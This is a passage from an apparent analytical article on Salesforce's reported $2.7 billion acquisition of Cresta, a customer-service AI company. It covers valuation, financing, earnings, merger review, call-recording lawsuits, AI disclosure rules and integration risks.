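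AI labs are a different kind of competitor because they sell the models directly. An airline with good engineers could connect GPT-Live to a phone line and its reservation system and pay OpenAI by the minute, but it would have to build the identity checks, transfers and tests itself. In the utility benchmark, agents with the same language model had uneven results, which suggests that this work can matter a lot. According to Deutscher, even Anthropic, which makes some of the strongest models, is a customer of Fin.

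Better voice models will probably make some of Cresta's work less valuable. GPT-Live already handles "mm-hm" better than the chains in the freight test, and a future model may need little help with interruptions or accents. A new model can't so easily replace the connections to old booking systems, the records of how a company's best representatives handle difficult calls, or the guidance for calls that people still take. Salesforce's reasons for buying Cresta will last longer if it is mainly paying for these.

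## Is $2.7 billion a high price, and can Salesforce afford it?

The reported price is high for a company of Cresta's size, at between 13 and 27 times its yearly revenue, but Salesforce can afford it. Whether Salesforce is overpaying depends mostly on how fast Cresta is growing, which neither company has disclosed.

The $2.7 billion price is about ten times what Cresta has raised from investors. It is 69% above the $1.6 billion valuation that Cresta announced in 2022, and about 3.6 times Forge Global's estimate of its value in 2024. If Cresta has the same number of shares as in 2024, the price comes to about $16 a share. An investor who paid $4.51 a share in the 2024 round would more than triple their money in a little over two years, while one who paid $13.59 in 2022 would gain about 20% in five years. The real payouts will differ because Cresta has probably issued more shares to its staff,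 and because early investors often have special rights when a company is sold.

### The price as a multiple of revenue

Young software companies may have no profit, so buyers often judge their price by dividing it by a year's revenue to get a price-to-revenue multiple. For subscription software, they often use annual recurring revenue, which had passed $100 million at Cresta by April 30, 2026.

| Cresta's annual recurring revenue | Multiple at the reported price |
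|---|---|
| $100 million | 27 |
| $150 million | 18 |
| $200 million | 13.5 |

So a multiple of 27 is roughly the upper limit, unless Cresta has shrunk since April. Cresta said in 2024 that its recurring revenue had nearly quadrupled in two years, which means it was almost doubling each year. If recurring revenue is doubling in the year from April 2026, it was about $140 million when Cresta signed the agreement in November, which makes the multiple 19, and will be about $200 million around the time the deal closes. If it is growing at 50% a year instead, it was about $122 million in November, and the multiple was 22.

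### Other deals for similar companies

Salesforce is paying much less for each dollar of Braze's revenue. Deutscher (2026), in *Salesforce to acquire marketing automation provider Braze for $5.66B*, reported that Braze had revenue of $227.2 million in its latest quarter, up 26% from a year earlier. At that rate, Braze's annual revenue would be $909 million, so Salesforce is paying about 6 times revenue. That price is about 58% above Braze's last share price, which valued the company at roughly four times its revenue.

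Salesforce put the price of Fin at about $3.6 billion. That would be about 9 times Fin's annual recurring revenue, which was probably around $400 million, much of it from the older help-desk software it sold as Intercom. Fin's AI agent was growing faster than that software, so a buyer would have valued the agent at a higher multiple.

The closest comparison is probably Cognigy, a German company whose AI agents answer calls and chats for large companies. NICE agreed to buy it in July 2025 for about $955 million, roughly 11 times the $85 million or so in annual recurring revenue that NICE expected Cognigy to have. Because that revenue was a forecast, it is fairer to use a forecast for Cresta too. With forecast revenue of $200 million, Cresta's multiple would be 13.5, only slightly higher than Cognigy's.

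| Company | What the value is | Value | Yearly revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braze | Agreed price, 2026 | $5.66 billion | $909 million | 6 |
| Fin | Purchase price, 2026 | $3.6 billion | Probably about $400 million | 9 |
| Cognigy | Purchase price, 2025 | $955 million | About $85 million (forecast) | 11 |
| Cresta | Reported price, 2026 | $2.7 billion | $100 million to $200 million | 13.5 to 27 |
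| Sierra | Funding round, 2025 | $10 billion | About $100 million | 100 |

At $2.7 billion, Cresta looks cheap compared with Sierra, which was valued at $10 billion in 2025 and passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue that November. Investors also valued Decagon at $4.5 billion in January 2026. Both valuations may have changed since.

However, a funding round's valuation is not a purchase price. Investors in a round usually buy a small part of the company, and the valuation applies the price of their shares to all the others. Their shares often give them the right to be repaid first if the company sells for less than they hoped, so they can accept a higher price than they would for ordinary shares. A buyer of the whole company has to pay for every share. The estimated drop in Cresta's own valuation after 2022 shows that such figures can be unreliable.

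The price is reasonable if Cresta keeps growing quickly but hard to defend otherwise. At Braze's multiple, $2.7 billion would buy a company with about $430 million in revenue. Starting from $100 million, Cresta would reach that in about two years if it doubled every year, in three and a half years at 50% annual growth, and in more than six years at Braze's 26%. Six years is a long time in a market where new voice models come out every few months.

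Salesforce could also earn back the price through its own products. Suppose it wants a return of 10% a year, or $270 million. That is about 3% of the roughly $9 billion Service Cloud brought in during fiscal 2025. If owning Cresta stopped customers from canceling 3% of their Service Cloud subscriptions, Salesforce would still get most of that return after the cost of serving those customers, even without any profit from Cresta itself. This is probably why Salesforce could justify paying more than an investor with no CRM business to protect. It also means that Cresta's revenue alone isn't enough to judge whether the price was too high.

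### Can Salesforce pay for it?

The reported price is about 6% of the revenue Salesforce forecasts for fiscal 2027, and about 11% of the $25 billion it just spent buying back its own shares. It is also about 1.8 times Salesforce's third-quarter free cash flow of $1.47 billion. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after running its business and paying for equipment and other long-term assets.

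Salesforce can afford the deal more easily than the comparison with one quarter's cash flow suggests. Many of its customers pay for a year in advance around the end of January, so most of the cash arrives in winter and spring. Free cash flow was about $14 billion in fiscal 2026. About $6.3 billion of that came in the first quarter, more than twice the reported price of Cresta. Salesforce expects to close the deal in the same part of the year.

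Salesforce's purchases of Fin, Braze and Cresta total about $12 billion, or roughly ten months of its free cash flow. Salesforce has already paid for Fin. It has agreed to pay cash for Braze and expects to complete that deal in fiscal 2028, which starts on February 1, so it could owe about $8.4 billion for Braze and Cresta within a few months. It also pays dividends, which came to $366 million in the third quarter. Salesforce may therefore want to borrow some of the money, although it hasn't said how it will pay for Cresta.

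Salesforce has more debt than it did a year ago because it borrowed to pay for the $25 billion buyback. Borrowing the full $2.7 billion for Cresta at an assumed 5% would add $135 million a year in interest. That is more than Cresta's entire annual recurring revenue as of April, but less than 2% of Salesforce's annual net income at the third quarter's rate. Salesforce could therefore overpay badly for Cresta without endangering itself.

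### The results of December 2

Salesforce reported revenue of $11.63 billion for the quarter to October 31, up 13% from a year earlier and above the $11.47 billion that analysts expected, according to Wheatley. Adjusted earnings were $4.14 a share, compared with an expected $3.44.

The rise in earnings per share overstates how well the business did. Net income fell by 2.5%, to $2.03 billion, Xinhua reported, while unadjusted earnings per share rose by 13%. Earnings per share rose because a buyback left fewer shares to divide the profit among. Salesforce retired 133 million shares through the buyback, reducing its share count by 14%, according to 东方财富网's *赛富时：2027财年第三财季营收116亿美元同比增13%* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's filing.

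Gains on investments also added $0.47 a share to adjusted earnings, according to Jadeja (2026), in *Salesforce Beat Earnings but Is Down 10% and Nearly 28% This Year*. Without them, adjusted earnings would have been $3.67 a share, still above what analysts expected. Such gains come from changes in the value of stakes in other companies, so they have little to do with how well Salesforce's software is selling and may not happen again next quarter.

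Interest is probably the main reason net income fell. Salesforce's operating margin rose from 21.3% to 22.8%, which works out to about $470 million more operating profit than a year earlier. Yet net income fell by about $60 million, so the combined effect of items outside operating profit, such as interest, tax and investment gains, was more than $500 million worse than the year before. At the same assumed rate of 5%, the buyback debt would cost about $310 million a quarter in interest.

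Investors reacted mostly to the forecast. Salesforce expects revenue of $12.14 billion to $12.29 billion in the quarter ending January 31, 2027, while analysts had expected $12.34 billion. Its earnings forecast of $3.39 to $3.41 a share was also below the expected $3.55. The midpoint of the revenue range is only about 1% short, and Salesforce said exchange rates would cost it around $50 million, which may account for part of the gap. Free cash flow in the third quarter was also well below the $1.94 billion analysts expected.

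Salesforce's shares, which fell more than 10% in after-hours trading, were still down about 10% the next day, according to *Акции Salesforce дешевеют на 10% после выхода отчетности* (2026), a report by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ. ПРАЙМ and Jadeja both attribute the fall to the weak forecast.

The Cresta deal explains little, if any, of this fall. The deal and its reported price had been public for a month, so investors had already had time to react to them. The third-quarter results include nothing from Cresta, and neither does the forecast if the deal closes on schedule. Even if investors had decided that Cresta was worthless, that would explain only a small part of the loss. A 10% fall in the share price takes $10 billion off the value of a $100 billion company, which is nearly four times Cresta's reported price, and Salesforce is worth more than $100 billion.

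The change in Salesforce's share price on November 3, the first full trading day after the announcement, would be a better test. It would still be a poor one, because the shares can easily move more on a normal day than they would in response to a $2.7 billion purchase. Investors may well dislike Salesforce's acquisitions as a whole, and that could have contributed to the December fall, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the disappointing forecast.

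### Is Salesforce buying its growth?

One complaint about Salesforce is that its acquisitions hide slow growth in its existing business. For a year after Salesforce buys a company, that company's revenue counts as growth, even if neither business sells more than before. Organic growth excludes that added revenue.

Benioff told analysts on December 2 that the core business was strong and called the subscriptions that customers buy for their employees "durable", according to Wheatley. A rough check on the core business is to leave out Informatica, which Salesforce bought in November 2025 and which contributed $470 million this year. Revenue in the same quarter of 2025 was $10.26 billion, with nothing from Informatica, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce delivers strong Q3 as Agentforce, Data 360 surge* (2025).

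| Third-quarter growth | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 as reported | Fiscal 2027 without Informatica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 9% | 13% | 8.8% |
| Subscription and support revenue | 10% | 14% | About 9% |

About a third of the reported growth therefore came from Informatica. The rest of the business grew at nearly the same rate as in the year before. Salesforce (2025) reported revenue growth of 9% for that earlier year, or 8% without the effect of exchange rates. The critics are right that growth jumped from 9% to 13% because of buying Informatica, as is Benioff that the core business hasn't collapsed so far.

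The true organic rate is a little lower than 8.8%, because Salesforce completed its purchases of Contentful and Fin in September and hasn't said how much revenue they added. Every $50 million they added would lower the rate by half a percentage point. If Fin's revenue was around $400 million a year, it contributed a little over $50 million in the seven weeks Salesforce owned it, so organic growth was probably about 8%.

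The same effect makes the forecast look worse than it is. Salesforce expects growth of 8% to 10% in the fourth quarter, down from 13%, but growth is dropping mostly because Salesforce already owned Informatica for most of the same quarter a year earlier. Without Fin and the few extra weeks of Informatica, the forecast implies organic growth of perhaps 7% to 8%, so there may be a mild slowdown. Analysts knew when Salesforce had bought Informatica, though, so this doesn't explain why the forecast was below theirs.

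The figures for signed contracts are mixed. Salesforce had $33.6 billion of contracted revenue due within 12 months, up 14%, again with help from Informatica. It expects that growth to slow to 9% in the fourth quarter, while analysts expected 11%. Contracted revenue due after more than 12 months rose only 5%, from $30.1 billion to $31.7 billion. Benioff said that Salesforce had "extended contract duration across all segments", but if customers were generally signing for longer, this later revenue should have grown faster than the revenue due within a year. He may have meant only new contracts, which take time to change the total.

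Cresta would be a poor choice for a company that wanted to buy growth. Even with $200 million in revenue, it would add only about 0.4 percentage points to Salesforce's growth. Braze would add about 2 points for roughly twice the price. Salesforce paid even less per dollar of revenue for Informatica, which cost about $8 billion and now brings in nearly $1.9 billion a year. Salesforce must want something from Cresta other than its current revenue.

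### Counting tasks instead of revenue

Salesforce could best ease worries about its growth by showing that its AI revenue is rising quickly. On December 2 it gave a new figure for how much customers use its AI products, but not for how much they pay for them.

Salesforce measures usage in Agentic Work Units, each of which is roughly one task completed by an AI agent or AI feature. It counted 7.2 billion in the quarter, compared with 4 billion in an earlier period, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). Salesforce had recalculated the 4 billion figure, presumably because it had changed what it counts. The 80% increase is hard to interpret without knowing which tasks the new count includes.

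A task is also much smaller than a solved problem. When a traveler asks to fly on Sunday, the software might look up the customer's record, search for flights, change the booking and write a summary. That could count as four tasks for one call, even if the traveler gave up and phoned again. The count would also go up if Salesforce's agents needed more steps for the same request. It shows that customers are using the products more, but not whether those products work or earn much money.

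The latest revenue figures are older. EconoTimes cites combined annual recurring revenue of nearly $3.9 billion, up more than 210% in a year, for Agentforce and Data 360, Salesforce's product for bringing a company's data together. In August, Salesforce said that Agentforce's own annualized revenue had risen 240%. Agentforce has clearly become a real business, but the combined total includes Informatica's cloud subscriptions, so some of the growth came from buying Informatica.

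Outsiders will have trouble following Cresta's results after the deal closes. Salesforce (2026) now divides its revenue into two main categories, "Agentforce Apps" and one that covers Data 360, the Salesforce platform and everything else. Despite its name, Agentforce Apps also includes older products that people use without any AI agent. Cresta's revenue would most likely go there, where even $200 million a year would be too small to notice unless Salesforce reported it separately.

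## What could delay the deal or reduce its value?

A long merger review is the most likely cause of a serious delay, though there is no public sign of one so far. Most events that could reduce the deal's value would happen after closing. Cresta relies on phone platforms whose owners compete with Salesforce, and callers have begun suing companies that sell software like Cresta's.

### US merger review

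The Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department share the job of reviewing mergers in the United States. Companies must notify both of most purchases worth more than about $134 million, and then wait 30 days before closing. The filings describe the deal and the competition between the two companies, and include some internal documents. If neither agency sees a problem, the companies can close when the 30 days end.

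An agency that wants more information sends a "second request", a demand for a much larger set of documents and data. The companies then can't close the deal until 30 days after both have supplied the material, and a full investigation often takes close to a year. The agencies send second requests in only about 2% or 3% of the deals reported to them. A buyer can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives the agency another 30 days and sometimes avoids a second request.

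These filings are confidential. There are no public reports of a second request or of an objection from any regulator, but it is early for either. If the companies filed two weeks after they announced the deal, the first waiting period would end around December 16.

Salesforce's earlier purchases give some idea of how long the process takes.

| Company | Agreement announced | Purchase completed | Days |
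|---|---|---|---|
| Listen Labs | September 29, 2026 | November 2, 2026 | 34 |
| Regrello | August 18, 2025 | October 1, 2025 | 44 |
| Fin | June 15, 2026 | September 10, 2026 | 87 |
| Contentful | June 1, 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 92 |
| Informatica | May 27, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 175 |
| Slack | December 1, 2020 | July 21, 2021 | 232 |
| Cresta | November 2, 2026 | Expected February to April 2027 | 91 to 179 |

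The dates for Regrello, which makes software for automating business processes, come from Salesforce (2025). Fin is the best comparison because it sells a similar product and cost a similar amount. In June, Salesforce said the Fin deal needed regulatory clearances and should close in the quarter that began on November 1, but it closed more than seven weeks before then. If the Cresta deal also took 87 days, as Fin's did, it would close on January 28, slightly ahead of Salesforce's forecast.

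A second request, in which antitrust regulators ask for more information, could delay the deal. The Justice Department sent one in February 2021 over Salesforce's purchase of Slack, the workplace messaging company, and that deal took almost eight months to close. If the Cresta purchase took as long, it would close around June 22, about seven weeks late. But Slack cost roughly ten times as much as Cresta, so it was more likely to attract regulators' attention.

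A delay of that length would do little direct financial damage, because Cresta would keep earning revenue and Salesforce would keep its money for longer. The uncertainty would do more harm, since staff may look for other jobs and customers may put off signing long contracts. Until the deal closes, antitrust law also prevents the companies from coordinating prices or dividing up customers.

### What regulators could ask

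Merger reviewers would probably first ask whether Salesforce and Cresta compete for the same customers. Salesforce already sold Agentforce Voice, and it completed its purchase of Fin less than two months before announcing the Cresta deal. An agency could request each company's records of won and lost sales to see how often large companies had chosen between the two. If Agentforce Voice mostly handles simple calls, it may rarely compete with Cresta for a sale, which would help Salesforce's case.

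The antitrust agencies could also ask about access to customer records. Sierra and Decagon need those records to do their work, and many of their customers keep them in Salesforce. Owning Cresta would give Salesforce more reason to make that access slow or expensive. The agencies' 2023 merger guidelines also allow them to examine a series of acquisitions together, and Salesforce has made at least nine in a year.

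A lawsuit to block the deal still looks unlikely, because a company that wants a voice agent can buy one from Sierra, Decagon, Google, Amazon or its contact-center platform. Antitrust agencies also let the Fin purchase close quickly, although buying Cresta would remove one more independent supplier.

Regulators outside the United States can also intervene. After Salesforce bought the data analysis company Tableau in 2019, the UK's competition authority made it run the two businesses separately for several months before approving the deal. Cresta is much smaller than Tableau was, so a similar intervention is less likely, but Germany and Austria can review a purchase based on its price even when the company being bought has little revenue.

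### Partners that are also rivals

Cresta's software needs the live audio of a call, which on most calls comes from another company's platform. Genesys and Five9 have given Cresta access because their customers want it, even though both sell AI products of their own. Salesforce has also sold a phone system since March, so after the deal Genesys would be passing its customers' calls to a company that wants to replace it.

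Salesforce also owns part of Genesys. In July 2025, Genesys announced that Salesforce and ServiceNow would each invest $750 million in it at a valuation of about $15 billion, which implies a stake of around 5% for each. Genesys bought shares in Cresta in 2022, so it will profit from the sale if it still has them. Salesforce's stake in Genesys gives it only a weak reason not to harm the company. If Salesforce took a customer from Genesys, it would bear about 5% of the resulting loss in Genesys's value and keep all of the new revenue.

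Dina reported that Salesforce promised to keep supporting customers' current platforms, but Salesforce didn't specify what that support would include. For an airline that runs Cresta on Genesys, Salesforce could release a new feature in December that it had released for its own phone system in March. It could also offer a discount to customers who buy both its phone system and Cresta, or pay its salespeople more for selling the two together. Cresta would still work on Genesys, but each year the airline would have a stronger reason to switch to Salesforce's phone system.

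The platform companies could in turn raise the price of the audio feed or reserve the fastest connection for their own voice agents. Even a small extra delay would matter, because callers already wait longer for a voice agent's reply than for a person's.

Salesforce has restricted outside companies before without cutting them off. In May 2025, it changed the terms of Slack's programming interface to stop other software companies from copying customers' messages in bulk or storing them for long. That hurt companies such as Glean, which sells search across all of a business's documents and messages. Glean could still connect to Slack, but its product became less useful there. Salesforce presented the change as a safeguard for customers' data.

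Fin is a more encouraging example. When the purchase closed, Salesforce (2026) said that Fin works with the help desks companies already use, including competitors' products. Salesforce has a commercial reason to maintain that support, because it would lose much of what it bought if it dropped customers on other platforms. But it completed the purchase only in September, which is too recent for any neglect to show.

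The promise has drawn little public reaction. Picu thinks Salesforce wants more of its customers' AI to run inside its own platform, which is hard to reconcile with lasting neutrality. A customer on Genesys or Five9 would be safer with a contract that commits Salesforce to release dates for new features and a connection speed, and lets the customer leave if Salesforce misses them.

### Lawsuits over recorded calls

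California's 1967 Invasion of Privacy Act lets people sue for $5,000 per violation. Section 631 forbids secretly tapping a call or learning its contents in transit, and section 632 forbids recording a confidential call unless everyone on it agrees. A company can't be liable under section 631 for eavesdropping on a call it takes part in, but an outsider can. Many of the suits against makers of call software therefore depend on whether the supplier counts as an outsider or as part of the company's equipment.

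In June 2025, Judy Galanter of California sued Cresta in *Galanter v. Cresta Intelligence*. She alleges that Cresta's software recorded, transcribed and analyzed her call to a business without her consent. According to Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, she admits hearing that the call might be "monitored or recorded for quality purposes", but says nobody told her about another company's AI.

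Galanter wants to represent every Californian who called the same business and whose conversation Cresta recorded, a group that Fisher Phillips says could include tens of thousands of people. She is asking for $5,000 per call under each of two provisions. For 30,000 calls, that would total $300 million, or 11% of Cresta's reported price. Defendants rarely pay close to the maximum, but the risk of owing that much gives them a strong reason to settle.

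There is no widely reported ruling or settlement in the case. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, surveyed similar suits in May and didn't mention this one. It may have been settled quietly or withdrawn, or it may be moving slowly. Plaintiffs sometimes drop such suits. A man who sued ASAPP, another supplier of customer service AI, over his calls to JetBlue did so within months, according to Bloomberg Law's *ASAPP Inc Shakes Off Privacy Lawsuit Over JetBlue Customer Calls* (2025).

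The most influential case, *Ambriz v. Google*, concerns Google's Contact Center AI, the business that Cresta's chief executive, Ping Wu, co-founded before leaving Google. Much like Cresta's, the software can answer callers or make suggestions to representatives. A judge dismissed the first version of the suit in 2024 because the calls were to Verizon, and section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents (Inside Class Actions, 2024). The plaintiffs rewrote their complaint, and on February 10, 2025, the court let it proceed.

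Google argued that its software was "the modern equivalent of a tape recorder", but the court let the case continue because Google was capable of using the calls for its own benefit, whether or not it had done so (Goodwin, 2025). Other judges have required evidence that the supplier actually used the data. The ruling did not decide the case, which was still open in December 2025. By then, more than a dozen similar suits had followed, according to *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (Aiello, 2025).

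Judges have disagreed about those suits. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025) reports that Invoca, which analyzes calls for AT&T, must face the suit against it. ConverseNow, whose voice agent took a caller's order for Domino's, must also face its suit, according to Wilson Sonsini (2025). The ConverseNow case matters for Cresta because the judge allowed an eavesdropping claim against software that answered the phone itself and so might have counted as a participant in the call.

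Two suppliers fared better in court because they also carry the calls. In December 2025, a San Francisco court ruled that Dialpad was immune under the California law because it is a telephone company and its AI was part of its service, according to *S.F. Court Rejects Claims That Dialpad's AI Enhancements Violate Wiretapping Law* (2025) by Keker, Van Nest & Peters, Dialpad's own lawyers. Farley and Saladrigas describe a similar result for RingCentral in Illinois under the federal wiretap law, which exempts communication providers acting in the ordinary course of business.

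If other courts follow these rulings, Salesforce may face less legal risk when a customer uses Salesforce's phone system than when Cresta listens to a call on another company's. That would give Salesforce a legal reason to favor its own platform. Cresta might also argue that it acts as an agent of a telephone company on calls to Comcast or Cox, as Google successfully did with Verizon in 2024. But the suit against Invoca went ahead even though the calls were to AT&T.

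A plaintiff must show real harm to sue in federal court, and some defendants win by arguing that the caller suffered none. A judge threw out a case against Talkdesk because questions about store hours and events were not private enough, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talkdesk Suit Over Recorded Help Calls Lacks Standing to Proceed* (2025). Aiello expects this defense to become more common after an appeals court used similar reasoning in August 2025 to reject a suit over website tracking. The defense would probably help Cresta less against a traveler who has read out a card number. Plaintiffs who fail in federal court can also often try a state court, where the rule on harm is looser.

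California's SB 690 would originally have ended these suits by exempting recording for a "commercial business purpose", and the state senate passed that version 35 to 0. The version that both houses passed in August 2026 covers only suits over tools that log who is communicating with whom, according to Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA "Pen Register" Suits* (2026). The bill tracker GovBuddy's *SB 690* lists it as signed. The bill doesn't protect Cresta, because Cresta's software deals with what callers say.

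The obvious remedy is a clearer announcement at the start of the call. Farley and Saladrigas warn that "This call may be recorded" may not be enough if another company's software is analyzing the conversation live. A better message would disclose that analysis and give the caller a chance to object. This change would cost almost nothing, but it wouldn't help with calls already made.

A supplier could also promise not to use the calls for its own purposes. Cresta would lose more by doing this, because it has built its products by learning from large numbers of real conversations. Under the test in *Ambriz*, a supplier might also need to show that it couldn't use the data, even if it never did.

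Salesforce will probably inherit any liability Cresta has, and plaintiffs may find Salesforce more attractive to sue because it has billions in yearly cash flow. The contract could make Cresta's owners cover some of the cost, but its terms are not public. Cresta's customers could also be sued. Farley and Saladrigas say that plaintiffs' lawyers look for future defendants among the customers that suppliers name publicly, and Salesforce's announcement named Marriott, Comcast and Alaska Airlines.

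### Telling callers they are speaking to software

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required suppliers to design AI systems that talk to people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the conversation. The rule makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person, but a supplier would be unwise to rely on it because a good voice agent is designed to sound natural. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. For Salesforce, 3% would be about $1.4 billion.

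Compliance takes one sentence at the start of the call, but disclosure could still make some voice agents less effective. In the debt collection experiment, borrowers kept fewer of the promises they made to software than of those they made to people. Disclosure could hurt a business more if it uses a voice agent to sell or to win back customers than if it uses one to change flight bookings.

European law may be a bigger problem for Cresta's software for representatives. The AI Act bans systems that infer workers' emotions from their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A supplier can still use a transcript to score what a representative said. But the Act classes software that evaluates workers' performance as high-risk, so it will have to meet requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight when the rules for high-risk systems take effect.

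The United States has no general federal rule that a voice agent must identify itself when a customer calls, but it does restrict the calls that voice agents make. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, so a company generally needs a person's consent before its voice agent phones them. For a sales call, that consent must be in writing. People can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the company broke the rule knowingly.

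Whether the law applies to a call can depend on how the call begins. In January 2026, a federal appeals court rejected a claim about a text message containing a video with a recorded voice, because the recipient had to press play. According to Kelley Drye's *TCPA Tracker* (2026), the court held that the law covers only how someone makes or initiates a call. The case didn't involve AI, but it leaves room to argue about whether the law covers a call that a representative starts and then hands to a voice agent. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2025, judges also don't have to accept the commission's reading of the law.

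The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill that Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced in July 2025, would go further. It would require businesses to say at the start of a call if they are using AI, and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027, but its sponsors, who come from both parties, could reintroduce it.

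The right to a transfer would affect Cresta's value more than the disclosure would. In the earlier example, the voice agent kept 650 of 1,000 calls. If a fifth of those callers asked for a person as soon as they heard they could, its containment rate would fall from 65% to 52%. The airline would save less, and Salesforce would earn less if it charged by the call. A voice agent that solved problems well would lose fewer of these callers. The law would also probably increase demand for Cresta's guidance for representatives.

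### Putting the companies together

Salesforce has not yet said which of its overlapping products it will recommend for a large company's phone calls, and splitting them between divisions could make that decision harder. Salesforce says Fin is part of its AI Labs division, while Cresta is due to join Service Cloud, which Kishan Chetan runs along with Agentforce. Two executives could end up with competing voice agents and separate sales targets. Salesforce also expects to acquire Braze at about the same time as Cresta, so the same managers and engineers may have to handle both.

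Customers choosing between Cresta and Agentforce Voice this winter face the risk that Salesforce may stop developing the one they pick. When Salesforce described the risks of the Fin deal, it included "potential disruptions to business relationships" caused by the announcement. Picu adds that regulated companies such as banks will need convincing that the combined products are dependable, and that it is also unclear how much customers will have to pay.

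Technical integration can take more than a decade. Salesforce bought the email marketing company ExactTarget for about $2.5 billion in 2013 and made it the core of Marketing Cloud. The purchase gave Salesforce a large new business, but the product kept running on its own technology, and Salesforce didn't launch a version of Marketing Cloud built on its main platform until 2024. If Cresta followed the same course, Salesforce could sell plenty of it but link conversations to records little better than it could through a partnership.

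Staff departures could reduce the deal's value. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher who studied US start-ups, found that about a third of the workers who joined a company through an acquisition left within a year, compared with 12% of its regular hires. At that rate, Cresta would lose about 200 of its roughly 600 employees. Retention pay would reduce that number, but it often only delays departures. Salesforce would particularly miss the people who know how to connect a voice agent to an old reservation system.

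Leaders have left Salesforce's larger acquisitions too. The chief executives of Slack and Tableau both announced their departures in December 2022, about a year and a half after the Slack purchase closed and more than three years after Tableau's. Bret Taylor joined Salesforce in 2016, when it bought Quip, the document software company he had co-founded. He became co-chief executive, then left in early 2023 and helped start Sierra. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. It makes an exception for owners who sell their shares, so Salesforce may be able to bind Cresta's founders and senior managers, but probably not most of its engineers.
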